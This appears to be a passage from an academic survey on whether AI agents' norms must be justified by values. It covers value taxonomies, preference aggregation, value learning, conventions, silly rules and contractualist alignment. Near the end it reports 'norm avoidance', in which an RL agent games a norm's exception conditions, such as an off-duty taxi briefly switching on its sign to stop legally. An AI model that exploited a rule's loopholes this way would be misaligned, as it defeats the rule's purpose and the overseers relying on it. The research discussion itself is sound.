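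Winikoff's 2026 study gives some evidence on whether explanations persuade people. It analysed 104 of the 161 responses collected, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations and one got none.

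Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, while with full explanations it was between 3.0 and 3.2 for both. But the medians without explanations were 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation differed significantly from none. In two of the six scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation. Winikoff suspects the full explanations were too long or complex.

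People who trusted technology in general also tended to trust these systems more, with correlations of 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone. Winikoff and Sidorenko had found a similar correlation of 0.46 among 74 people in the SAM survey.

The study concerned the actions of two machines, so it can't settle how people respond to explanations of norms. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that explaining a norm will increase acceptance. People might respond differently to a rule that restricts their own actions, since they would have more reason to care about its purpose.

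Whether people accept an explanation is also a poor measure of its quality. If established sellers pushed through a costly registration rule and defended it as a safety measure, they might persuade the newcomers it was meant to exclude. A better test is whether people who have heard the explanation can predict what an agent will do in a new case, or recognise a case where the norm defeats its purpose. The seller who says that the deadline leads to broken lamps would pass that test, and the operator can check whether she is right.

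## Whose values count and what they mean

If values justify norms, there must be some way to settle which values count, what each one means and how they rank. For example, a seller who is told that the shipping deadline makes the market fair may reply that it makes the market unfair, because she means something different by fairness.

### Who draws up the list

Osman and d'Inverno describe two ways of arriving at a list of values. Doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona started with four that their profession had already agreed on: doing good, not doing harm, respecting patients' autonomy, and justice. Others, such as pain control and cost efficiency, came up in discussion. For uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday favours, there was no initial list, and fairness emerged as a value in design meetings with potential users.

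The list therefore depends on who takes part, which Osman and d'Inverno expect to vary. A company that makes an assistive robot might set the robot's values itself, a hospital might leave the decision to an elected board of medical staff, and uHelp's users might vote. Each arrangement can leave somebody out. The hospital's board, for instance, could easily overlook a value that matters mainly to patients.

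### What a value means

People sometimes agree on a list of values only because its words are vague. *The Role of Values* (Pigmans, Aldewereld and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a value from a value conception, which is someone's interpretation of what the value requires in practice. Its example is water safety, which nobody opposes. One person may take it to mean strong flood defences, another low risk in the first place, and another quick recovery after a flood. Different conceptions support different norms. Someone who wants to prevent risk may favour a ban on building on riverbanks, while someone who trusts the dikes may see no need for one.

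Pigmans and colleagues suggest that focusing on values and people's conceptions of them could help with disputes like the one over the Hedwig polder, 299 hectares of reclaimed land in the south-west of the Netherlands. The decision to flood it, to make up for natural landscape lost earlier, dates from 1977, and residents, farmers, environmental groups and parliaments have fought over it ever since. But they had not yet tested their proposed model, and conceptions can't explain everything about such a dispute, because a farmer who is about to lose land has a reason to object however people interpret the values involved.

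Osman and d'Inverno put conceptions into a form that a program can use. Their value taxonomy is a graph with an abstract value at the top, more specific ideas below it, and properties that a program can check at the bottom. A branch may lack such a property until somebody works out what to measure. An idea can belong to more than one branch. Equal treatment, for example, comes under both equality and social justice. Each node can also have a number for its importance.

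Two branches of uHelp's taxonomy for fairness look like this:

- Fairness → reciprocity → balanced give and take → a member's requests for help stay in proportion to the help that member offers.
- Fairness → fair treatment → balanced division of labour → tasks are spread evenly among the volunteers.

A community of single parents wanted a norm to stop people from constantly asking for help without ever giving any. A community that supports older people rejected that norm because its older members should be able to ask for help without volunteering. It wanted a different norm, one that would keep any volunteer from having to do too much.

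Even at the bottom of the first branch, someone has to decide what counts as help. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a version that limits a member's requests to 125 per cent of the number of times that member has helped. Suppose Nadia offers to help twelve times, but people choose her only four times. She may make five requests if the program counts the favours she has done, or fifteen if it counts her offers. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that uHelp starts with the first rule and adds the second once it becomes clear that the first has shut out willing volunteers.

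Mistakes are also easy to make at this level. The text of their later paper requires requests to stay in proportion to offers, but its formula requires more requests than offers and gives a higher score as the ratio of requests to offers rises. A program using the formula as printed would reward the greedy behaviour the single parents wanted to prevent.

Osman and d'Inverno leave the abstract discussion to the people affected and the properties to engineers. This gives engineers a good deal of power, since the four formulas for equality gave different rankings of the same taxes. Most users can't check a formula, but they can say whether Nadia should be allowed a sixth request. Showing them cases like hers would be a better test of whether the program matches what they mean by "fairness" than asking them to approve the word.

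### Inferring a ranking from courts and stories

Bench-Capon and Modgil hold that an agent needs a value ordering that is acceptable to the society in which it acts. They suggest inferring one from court decisions and moral stories, where people have already ranked values.

To use court decisions, a program looks for orderings that would explain them. Suppose one court excuses an ambulance driver who broke the ban on vehicles in a park, and another excuses a passer-by who smashed a window to rescue someone from a fire. The first decision puts life above quiet, and the second puts life above property. There are six ways to rank three values, and two of them fit both decisions:

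- life > quiet > property
- life > property > quiet

Neither case compares quiet with property, so the program can't choose between these two. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that morality itself may fix only a partial order of values. That would still rule out some orderings. In their example, no acceptable ordering lets an ant with food to spare refuse to pay the grasshopper for singing that the ant requested.

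A designer could pick one of the remaining orderings and give it to every agent, but Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that this would impose the designer's own view of what is moral. They think some diversity may be welcome, because agents with different priorities could take on different roles. In the example, agents with either ordering would carry out both rescues. They would behave differently only when quiet and property conflicted, which makes them somewhat harder to predict but not callous.

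Fables and parables are useful because their authors wrote them to recommend a ranking of values, usually with a clear choice and an obvious lesson. But the lessons can conflict, as in the fable of the ant and the parable of the prodigal son, so someone has to decide which story the agents should learn from.

Bench-Capon and Modgil do not propose mining large sets of cases for patterns. Such methods find rules with a lot of support in the data, but the cases that matter here are exceptions, and a single judgment from a high court can settle one.

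Both sources show what a society has accepted, which may not be what it ought to accept. The courts of a feudal society would probably have ranked deference highly. Bench-Capon and Modgil assume that the moral ranking of values is at least compatible with the legal one, and they note that the law can change. In *Furman v Georgia* (1972), Justice Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote that precedent sometimes gives way to changing values. But if judges can correct the ranking in earlier decisions, they must be using some other standard, which a program that learned only from those decisions would not have.

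### Combining people's rankings

A designer can instead ask people how important each value is to them and combine the answers. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, treat this as a problem of ℓp-regression, which means finding the answer that is closest to everyone's according to a chosen measure of distance. In the simplest case, person i gives a value the importance xᵢ, and the program looks for the group's number x that makes this sum as small as possible:

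> |x₁ − x|ᵖ + |x₂ − x|ᵖ + … + |xₙ − x|ᵖ

The designer chooses p. Suppose two buyers and a seller in the lamp market each divide one point between safety and privacy. Each buyer gives 0.8 to safety and 0.2 to privacy, while the seller gives 0.1 to safety and 0.9 to privacy.

| p | Group's weight for safety | Group's weight for privacy | Distance from each buyer | Distance from the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
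| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

When p is 1, the program adds up the plain distances. Moving the group's answer towards the seller would move it away from two buyers, so it stays with the majority. A higher p makes large distances count for more, which moves the answer towards the seller. As p grows without limit, only the largest distance matters, and the answer settles halfway between the two sides. With the buyers' and seller's own views unchanged, safety ranks first until p reaches about 3.4, and privacy ranks first after that.

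Osman and d'Inverno describe this range as running from utilitarian, or maximum utility, to egalitarian, or maximum fairness. Both ends have drawbacks. At the utilitarian end, where p is 1, no answer the seller could give would lower the weight of safety. At the egalitarian end, the number of people who share a view has no effect, so a thousand more buyers who agreed with the first two would leave the result at 0.45. The seller could also gain by exaggerating, because claiming to care only about privacy would bring the weight of safety down to 0.40.

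To avoid choosing between these principles, *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) computes a consensus that takes several values of p into account. It adjusts their weights because earlier methods were heavily biased towards p = 1. But giving all the principles a balanced influence is also a choice that somebody could dispute.

People's views can also be combined by adding up how much each option benefits everyone, which is common, or by multiplying the benefits, which gives the Nash product. If one option gives two people 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 each, the first has the higher sum (10 against 8) but the second has the higher product (16 against 9). *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares the two rules on data from Value Kaleidoscope, a project meant to help with moral decisions, and reports that they give different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5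 per cent. Its results also suggest that people find the product more intuitive, although researchers have usually used the sum by default. That is a reason to reconsider the default, but people's intuitions about compromise could also be mistaken.

All these methods combine numbers, which makes sense only if the numbers measure the same thing. Two residents might both give water safety a weight of 0.9 and still disagree about whether to allow building on the riverbank. Osman and d'Inverno therefore call for methods that combine whole taxonomies and for ways to help people negotiate over what their values mean.

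### Judging a norm from another point of view

Agents can also keep their differences and each judge a norm separately. Montes proposes that human designers give each agent concrete goals that express its values in a particular setting. At work, gender equality might mean equal pay and equal chances of promotion, while at home it might mean sharing the housework evenly. Two agents can have different goals for the same value, and they can differ in how easily they are satisfied. For example, an agent that gives economic equality great weight accepts only a low Gini index, while another accepts a higher one.

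Each agent works out or simulates a norm's consequences and judges them by its own goals. The agents choose norms together by voting, arguing or negotiating. Montes accepts that the norms they choose may conflict with some agents' values.

Osman and d'Inverno give a formula that shows how much the point of view can matter. It multiplies the importance of each property by how well a community satisfies it, then averages the results. In their example, a community satisfies balanced give and take to degree 0.5 and an even division of labour to degree 0.9. Someone who gives these an importance of 1 and 0.5 would score its fairness as:

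> (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

The group supporting older people cares only about the division of labour, with an importance of 0.9, so it would score the same community at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Part of the gap between the two scores arises because the formula does not require the importance numbers to add up to a fixed total. Even a perfect community would score only 0.75 from the first point of view and 0.9 from the second. As shares of those maximums, the scores are 63 and 90 per cent, which is still a large difference.

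Osman and d'Inverno also distinguish between the values an agent has and the values others believe it has. An agent can use its beliefs about another's values to predict how the other would judge a norm, which differs from imagining itself in the other's place. A single parent who imagines herself at eighty might still expect to repay every favour, because she has imagined a different age but kept her own idea of fairness.

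Predictions of this kind can be wrong, so an operator who wants to know whether sellers consider a deadline fair should ask them. But if separate judgements show that a norm scores well from every point of view, the operator can adopt it without choosing p. The operator needs a way to combine the scores only when they conflict.

### Learning values from choices

Many people would struggle to put a number on how much they value safety. Two papers from 2026 describe programs that infer such numbers. The program in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of values and tries to learn what each means in a particular setting and how much weight an agent gives it. It represents each value's meaning as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation,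 and an agent's overall preference as a weighted sum of these rewards.

Each choice narrows down the weights. Suppose route A scores 8 for speed and 4 for safety, while route B scores 5 for speed and 6 for safety. Let w be the weight a driver gives to speed, so that safety has the weight 1 − w. If the driver prefers B, then:

> 5w + 6(1 − w) > 8w + 4(1 − w), so w < 0.4

If the driver later prefers a fast route to a slightly safer one, that sets a lower limit, and further choices bring the limits closer together.

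Two simulations test the method, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes on a road network based on Shanghai's. Learning what the values mean is especially hard in the firefighter test. The route test is difficult because the values are correlated. If the fastest road is usually also the safest, a driver who takes it reveals very little about whether speed or safety matters more to them. More generally, inferring rewards from behaviour is hard because many different rewards can explain the same actions.

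Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to groups. They ask agents to compare pairs of behaviours instead of relying on demonstrations, because a program that sees only people's best behaviour may learn to recognise it but not to rank worse behaviours. For each pair, an agent says which behaviour serves each value better and which it prefers overall. The program learns a shared meaning for each value from the value comparisons. It uses the overall preferences to sort the agents into groups with similar priorities, and it learns a set of weights and a way of behaving for each group.

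Keeping several groups can prevent a minority's priorities from disappearing into an average. But one measure of success, representativeness, is an average of how well the groups' weights predict their members' preferences. If the program predicted 95 of 100 agents perfectly and got every answer wrong for the other five, it would still score 0.95.

The method also assumes that members of a society nearly agree on what their values mean and differ mainly in how they rank them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example. The two uHelp communities disagreed about fairness, and treating them as one society would produce a shared meaning that fit at least one of them poorly. The program could detect the poor fit because it measures how closely the shared meaning matches each agent's answers.

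The tests of this second method also used artificial environments and compared it with an existing algorithm and simpler methods. Simulations can reasonably check whether a program recovers priorities that exist, but they don't show that people's choices come from stable weights. The paper on individual agents cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that quick intuitions drive most moral judgements. The paper accepts that a computable model of values may have to simplify.

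A person's choices can also reflect things other than values. A driver may avoid a safe toll road because she can't afford it. Even a perfectly accurate program would learn only people's actual priorities. If most sellers in the lamp market ranked profit above safety, the program would learn that ranking, and the operator would still have to decide whether to use it.

### The regress objection

Each of these methods depends on a rule about whose values count and how, such as "ask the doctors", "follow the courts" or "use p = 2". These rules are norms, since they tell people what to do when choosing values. If values justify norms, what justifies these? If another value does, somebody has to settle what that value means and how it ranks, which requires a further rule. If nothing does, at least one norm has no value to justify it, and norms rather than values seem to be the foundation.

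The three traders can't resolve this by voting on p. The two buyers would choose p = 1, the seller would choose the highest p available, and the buyers would win. But majority voting favours the larger group just as p = 1 does, so using it to choose p assumes an answer to the question they are trying to settle.

One reply is that a fair procedure can be enough to justify a norm. People who disagree about privacy may still accept a decision if they had a say in it and can reopen it later. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) support a version of this idea in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. After reviewing 172 papers, they define value alignment as an ongoing process that, among other things, balances the conflicting demands of different groups. On this view, a society needs a good way to keep revising its list of values but doesn't need a final one.

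But people can disagree about what makes a procedure fair. Giving every trader one vote treats them as equals, while giving votes in proportion to sales favours those with the most business at stake. Someone who defends equal votes by appealing to equality relies on a value that did not come from the procedure, while someone who says they need no defence accepts a norm without a value and so gives up the instrumental view for that norm. The reply still makes the problem smaller, because traders who are deeply divided over privacy may all accept equal votes. Some people go further and argue that a society doesn't need to agree on values at all.

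The other reply is that justification doesn't need a foundation, because norms and values can correct each other. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues describe a system of people and software as in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values. If they don't align, the system can move towards equilibrium by refining the norms or influencing the values. Nadia's case shows how this might work. Her community adopts a norm because it values reciprocity, sees that the norm shuts out a willing volunteer, and concludes that reciprocity should depend on favours offered instead of favours done. The norm's results have changed what the community means by reciprocity, and the community can use the new meaning to judge other norms.

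Coherence alone is too weak a test, however. The feudal version of the ant and grasshopper society was coherent, since its members valued deference and its norms required it. A market could likewise reach equilibrium if newcomers were persuaded to accept unfair rules, or if everyone who objected was driven away. Ajmeri and colleagues note that an equilibrium doesn't last, because members come and go and their values change. These changes give members chances to notice the society's mistakes, but only if those burdened by a norm can object to it without having to leave.

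Neither reply shows that values can justify everything, including the way people choose them. But the regress doesn't make norms the foundation either, because a norm also needs a reason why a society should have it and not another. The objection is most damaging to a designer who treats a value ordering as needing no further justification. An operator can avoid this by publishing the ordering along with who took part in setting it, how the operator combined their views and what each value means in practice. A seller who thinks the shipping deadline is unfair could then tell whether she disagrees with the operator's idea of fairness or with the weight it gave to people like her.

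## The case that norms can stand without values

Buyers and sellers in the lamp market can trade for years under rules that almost all of them follow, even if they never agree on what fairness means. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude from cases like this that norms depend less on values than the instrumental view suggests. Their examples include driving on the left and choosing the right feathers for an arrow.

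### Conventions

Suppose half the sellers write dates with the day first and half with the month first. A buyer who reads "delivery by 3/4" can't tell whether the seller means March or April. Either format would work if everyone used the same one.

Game theorists call this a coordination problem. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), explained how groups can solve such problems without a lawmaker. Roughly, a way of behaving is a convention in Lewis's sense if:

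- almost everyone in the group behaves that way
- almost everyone expects the others to do so
- almost everyone prefers to do so, as long as the others do
- some other way of behaving would have worked if everyone had followed it instead

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit treated coordination problems as one of the main situations that give rise to norms. An authority can also announce a solution, as the market's operator might do with dates.

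Values seem to matter very little here, since no value gives a reason to put the day first in a date. To use the market's format, a seller needs to know only that the others use it. Sanctions are hardly necessary, because a seller who breaks the convention mostly confuses its own customers. A method that scores norms by their effects on values gives both formats the same score, so it can't explain why the market has one and not the other.

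A defender of the instrumental view can reply that values justify having a rule without determining its content. Reliability is a good reason to have a rule about dates, even if the only reason for putting the day first is that most of the early sellers were European. Values also justify following a convention once it exists, as safety is a strong reason to drive on the left when everyone else does.

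Values can even justify changing a convention. Sweden drove on the left until September 1967, when it switched to the right to match its neighbours. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Facts like these can make one side of the road safer, although neither side is safer in the abstract.

Accepting this reply means conceding that even an agent with perfect knowledge of a society's values can't work out its conventions without watching what people do or asking them. It also means conceding that agents facing a pure coordination problem don't need explicit values. The design claim therefore fails for those agents, though it may still hold for whoever decides whether to change the convention.

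But pure coordination problems are less common than they look. The two mirror-image laws for the ring of stations worked equally well, but each guaranteed hot meals to a different kitchen. When the possible rules benefit different people, saying that any shared rule will do isn't enough, and the people who get the cold meals can reasonably ask for a better defence of the rule chosen.

### Silly rules

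Some norms don't even solve a coordination problem. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows, used nine, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. They use only dark feathers, and they keep their arrows warm in smoke, though cold arrows work. The others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

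Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if one person's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and "important" if it does. A rule that is silly in this sense can still matter a great deal to the people who follow it. To the Awá, for example, bright feathers belong to the world of spirits and ancestors.

Their model shows how silly rules could help a group in which ordinary members do the enforcing. Each round goes as follows:

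1. Each member decides whether to stay. One that leaves gets 0 from then on.
2. The program pairs members at random and picks a rule for each pair. One member is the potential victim of a violation and the other is a bystander.
3. Some members are punishers, who punish every violation they witness. They pay a small cost to signal this.
4. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher.
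5. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 when it doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way.

Leaving aside the payoff lost to signalling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the true proportion, so they estimate it as α/(α + β), where α counts the punishers they have seen and β counts the non-punishers. Both counts start from numbers that represent the member's prior belief.

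Silly rules add interactions without replacing important ones, so members can watch more bystanders between the occasions when they have something to lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if signalling is free, the loss from not knowing the proportion of punishers falls to zero as d, the share of interactions governed by silly rules, approaches 1. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions before deciding whether to stay. If d is 0.9999, that is 100 interactions, of which on average only 0.01 involves an important rule.

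They also simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents in each of many settings.

| Situation | Actual punishers | Starting counts (α and β) | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members are rightly confident about enforcement | 60% | 30 and 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often |
| Members lose confidence for no good reason | 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups keep more members, if signalling is cheap |
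| Members lose confidence and enforcement really is weak | 40% | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

The first result is that silly rules are a waste when members already know that the group enforces its rules. With 60 per cent punishers, a victim gains 0.2 on average when the rule is important. Each member is the victim half the time, so an important interaction is worth 0.1 to a member. If signalling reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.02 per interaction and there are nine silly interactions for every important one, a punisher gives up 0.2 to gain 0.1 and would do better to leave.

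Silly rules become useful when a member has little confidence in its estimate of the proportion of punishers. A member that starts with counts of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers still puts the proportion at 59 per cent after meeting one non-punisher. One that starts with counts of 1.2 and 0.8 lowers its estimate to 40 per cent and may leave a good group permanently. With enough silly rules, it can keep watching without losing too much. When silly rules made up 90 per cent of interactions, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Even the surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. Faster collapse is also a benefit when enforcement is weak, because members of such a group lose by staying.

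*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports a related benefit for agents that learn by trial and error to obey and enforce rules.

In the lamp market, a silly rule might require a green border around every listing. If other sellers quickly complain about missing borders, a newcomer can see, before risking any money, that people there enforce rules. But this works only if the same sellers also act against fraud. In the model, a punisher enforces every rule. In a real market, sellers might complain about missing borders because it takes no effort, but ignore fraud because reporting it takes an afternoon. Buyers who relied on the borders would then have false confidence. An operator that enforces the rules itself could publish its record on fraud instead of requiring borders.

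Silly rules refute the instrumental view if it requires each norm to serve a value by itself. But in the model, the green border helps members find out whether the market is safe to trade in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the "systemic functionality" of rules that have no direct function individually. So a value still justifies the rule, but that value belongs to the norm system as a whole.

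Moving the value in this way causes problems for some methods of choosing norms. A regulator who scores each candidate separately would give the green border 0 for safety and reject it to save money. A simulation would also miss the benefit, unless its agents could learn about enforcement from what they see. Agents that reason about values could also do damage if each concluded that the border was pointless and ignored it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a similar worry about large numbers of self-driving cars ignoring human drivers' silly rules.

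Agents also have a reason to distinguish silly rules from important ones. When complying with every rule would be very burdensome, an agent should give up the silly ones first, and it can't do that if it treats every rule it sees enforced as equally important. To tell them apart, it needs some idea of whom a violation would hurt, which is close to needing a value.

The systemic defence could also excuse too much. Suppose the operator makes new sellers display a humiliating badge and argues that the badge lets everyone see whether the market enforces its rules. A green border would show this equally well without humiliating anyone. As with conventions, the defence supports having some rule of this kind but doesn't settle which one, so other values can rule out the badge.

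Even so, an agent can't deduce a silly rule from values. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses this fact to test whether language models can learn a community's rules. It constructs 48 arbitrary norms, some based on instructions such as writing more than 400 words, and has the model infer them from the community's interactions. Since the norms are unlikely to appear in the training data, a model that follows one has probably learned it from the community.

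### Agreement for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often agree on a particular outcome while disagreeing about the theory behind it. For example, some people want to protect endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, while others do because they care about stable ecosystems or future medicines. Sunstein argued that leaving such disagreements unresolved lets people reach decisions in the time they have, without anyone having to give up a deep conviction.

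The shipping norm might rest on an agreement between groups that accept it for different reasons. Buyers accept the three-day limit because they want reliable deliveries. Small sellers accept it because a shorter limit would favour their large rivals, and carriers accept it because it spreads out their collections. The market can adopt the norm without anyone having to rank reliability against fair competition.

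On this account, a norm is justified when each party has a good enough reason to accept it, even if their reasons differ. This is compatible with the instrumental view, since each person's values still justify the norm for them. But it undermines the idea that a society must agree on one ordering of values before it can justify its norms.

The difficulty comes when circumstances change, for example if the carriers go on strike. Buyers still want refunds after three days, but small sellers want more time because, unlike their large rivals, they don't have their own vans. The three-day agreement doesn't settle this dispute. The parties could negotiate another narrow agreement, as Sunstein would probably recommend, but a trading program may have to act before they finish. A record of each party's reasons would at least show the program why they now disagree.

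### Appropriateness

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies contain a lot of disagreement that argument will not remove. Societies hold together, they say, because they have ways to resolve and prevent conflict, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. They reject the picture of a society as a group with a deep common objective, in which all disagreement is really misunderstanding.

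Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Unlike Lewis's definition, theirs doesn't require anyone to benefit. They define a sanction as any expression of approval or disapproval, so a smile counts as well as a fine. Behaviour is then normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the opposite. That pattern must be shared among strangers, not just within a family or circle of friends.

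Values aren't part of this definition, which also covers norms that nobody can state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Leibo and colleagues also doubt that designers need to specify as much as they once thought. They cite a 2016 example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones. Researchers expected the common sense this requires to be hard to write down. A system built on a language model can already infer that a phone probably belongs to someone, and its user can tell it to act like a human janitor.

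That is a strong case against writing out every value by hand. But a definition of what a norm is doesn't show which norms are worth keeping. The feudal version of the ant and grasshopper society would meet the definition as long as its members disapproved of serfs who acted above their rank. Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour, and they describe its function as helping people to live together and flourish. They need a standard to judge a behaviour bad or a society flourishing, so they still need values to decide what people ought to approve of.

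Their account does explain how a society can work before anyone has answered that question. It also gives a reason to answer it carefully, since they think an attempt to align a whole society may involve one group imposing its values on the others.

### Norms for roles

People who can't agree on values might still agree on what a particular kind of agent should do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that designers align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

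For instance, a seller's program in the lamp market would have to describe goods honestly and try to get its owner a good price. It wouldn't lie about the wiring even if its owner told it to, and it wouldn't try to maximise the satisfaction of everyone in the market. A program that advised buyers would follow different norms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as an alternative to adding up people's preferences. They object that aggregation gives people a reason to misreport what they want, as the seller did earlier when she exaggerated how much she cared about privacy. They also object that it confuses what people want overall with their judgement about a specific norm. A seller may want to win every sale and still agree that sellers' programs shouldn't lie.

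On a contractualist view, which bases norms on what people could justify to one another, a norm is justified when the people it affects agree to it on terms that benefit them and limit harm. They don't need to share a value ordering. But an agreement can be unfair, as when a small seller accepts terrible terms because there is no other market to join. To exclude such agreements, the negotiators need a standard of fairness or harm, so the regress objection applies to them as well.

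Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give values a larger role than their paper's title may suggest. They argue that a list of preferences represents values badly. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and AI systems should learn what evaluative words mean.

An agent that follows negotiated norms still has to interpret them in new cases. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests treating a rule as the stored result of a real or imagined negotiation, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the negotiation each time. If circumstances change, the agent can ask what the parties would agree to now. For example, a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" may no longer matter once the emergency is over.

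During the carriers' strike, a trading program could use this method to model a bargain between buyers and small sellers, perhaps two extra days in return for a discount. It doesn't need a ranking of values to do this, but it does need information on what each party cares about to predict which bargain they would accept. The program therefore still uses values, but as facts about the parties, and it doesn't have to combine them into a single ordering.

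### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Zhi-Xuan was also a core contributor to a later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes better models of both norms and values. Edelman and colleagues argue that preference orderings leave out why people prefer things, and that unstructured text is inadequate too. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. They call for "thick" models with enough structure to distinguish a value from a slogan or an addiction, and to record the reasons behind a norm.

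Edelman and colleagues allow that a rule can count as a norm because a community accepts it, it produces cooperation, or it came from a legitimate process. None of these tests requires the rule to serve a particular value. But they hold that people who share a norm need reasons for preferring it to the alternatives. They give the example of an AI moderator that applies a ban on slurs to members of a minority who have reclaimed the banned word for themselves. The moderator applies the rule correctly but works against the people it was presumably meant to protect.

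They also describe evidence that people share more values than their opinions suggest. In a study by Klingefjord and others, a language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with a fixed answer, such as following the Bible. When asked to reflect, they mentioned considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in that situation, and 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

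This is encouraging, but the method filters out ideological statements by design, so some of the convergence may come from the filter. People can also disagree with a result they consider fair. Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Developers of language models have had to choose between rules and judgement in practice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the constitution it published for its models in 2026, describes clear rules as predictable and easy to check but says they can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly. According to the paper, an approach that favours judgement is more robust to changing circumstances, at least in principle.

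*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* takes nearly the opposite approach. It builds on an earlier system in which a separate judge for each moral value, such as environmental sustainability, scored what a learning agent had just done. The new design replaces these judges with models of the stakeholders, adapted from the Jiminy advisor, which supply arguments about whether each norm applies. In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's model supplies an argument for exempting taxis unless they are off duty. The law enforcement model removes the exemption on high-speed roads and wherever there is a parking space nearby.

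For each action, the agent learns to predict the reward and how many norm violations will follow. It discards any action that exceeds a limit on violations and picks the most rewarding of the rest. Suppose stopping on a motorway would earn 100 points with one violation, and driving on to the next exit would earn 5 points with none. With a limit of zero, the agent drives on. If it combined rewards and violations in one score, a large enough reward could always outweigh a violation. In the thesis, such compromises are acceptable in ethics but not in a normative system, where the agent "simply follows the norms without reevaluating them".

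Values therefore have no explicit role in this system, and its norms have much of the authority that Raz described. But the thesis identifies a problem it calls norm avoidance, in which an agent evades a norm by manipulating the conditions under which the norm applies. For example, an off-duty taxi might learn to switch on its sign for a minute so that it can stop under the exception for working taxis. The thesis proposes ways to make this less likely, but says no existing method is guaranteed to prevent it. It also criticises other systems for ignoring agents that get round "the spirit of the norm". A designer can block a known trick without mentioning values, but recognising a new one usually requires knowing what the norm is for.

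Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question whether "value" is a useful enough term, because they consider it ambiguous and overused in writing on AI. They recommend the more precise vocabulary that philosophers have developed, particularly the idea of a reason, a fact that counts for or against an action. Reasons can explain, justify and guide what agents do, which is much of what researchers wanted values to do.

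A reason can still count when a stronger one outweighs it. If you break a dinner date to save a drowning child, your promise still explains why you feel you should apologise. In the lamp market, the seller is right to hold back the lamp because of the fire risk, but the promised date is still a reason to send it, and helps to explain why the buyer deserves an apology as well as a refund.

This leads Knoks and Slavkovik to criticise a system by Rodriguez-Soto and others that gives an agent a complete, fixed ranking of values. They say most philosophers think a consideration's importance varies with the situation. A child's welfare outweighs a dinner date when the child is drowning, but a promise might outweigh a child's welfare in another case. The objection applies to any agent with a single fixed value ordering. It has less force against the extended argumentation frameworks, in which someone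 can argue that a ranking doesn't apply to the case.

Reasons also make agreement easier. Two people can agree that you should donate to a medical charity because people are dying, even if one thinks only consequences matter and the other bases morality on respect for human dignity. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that such people need the deeper theory only to explain why the deaths are a reason.

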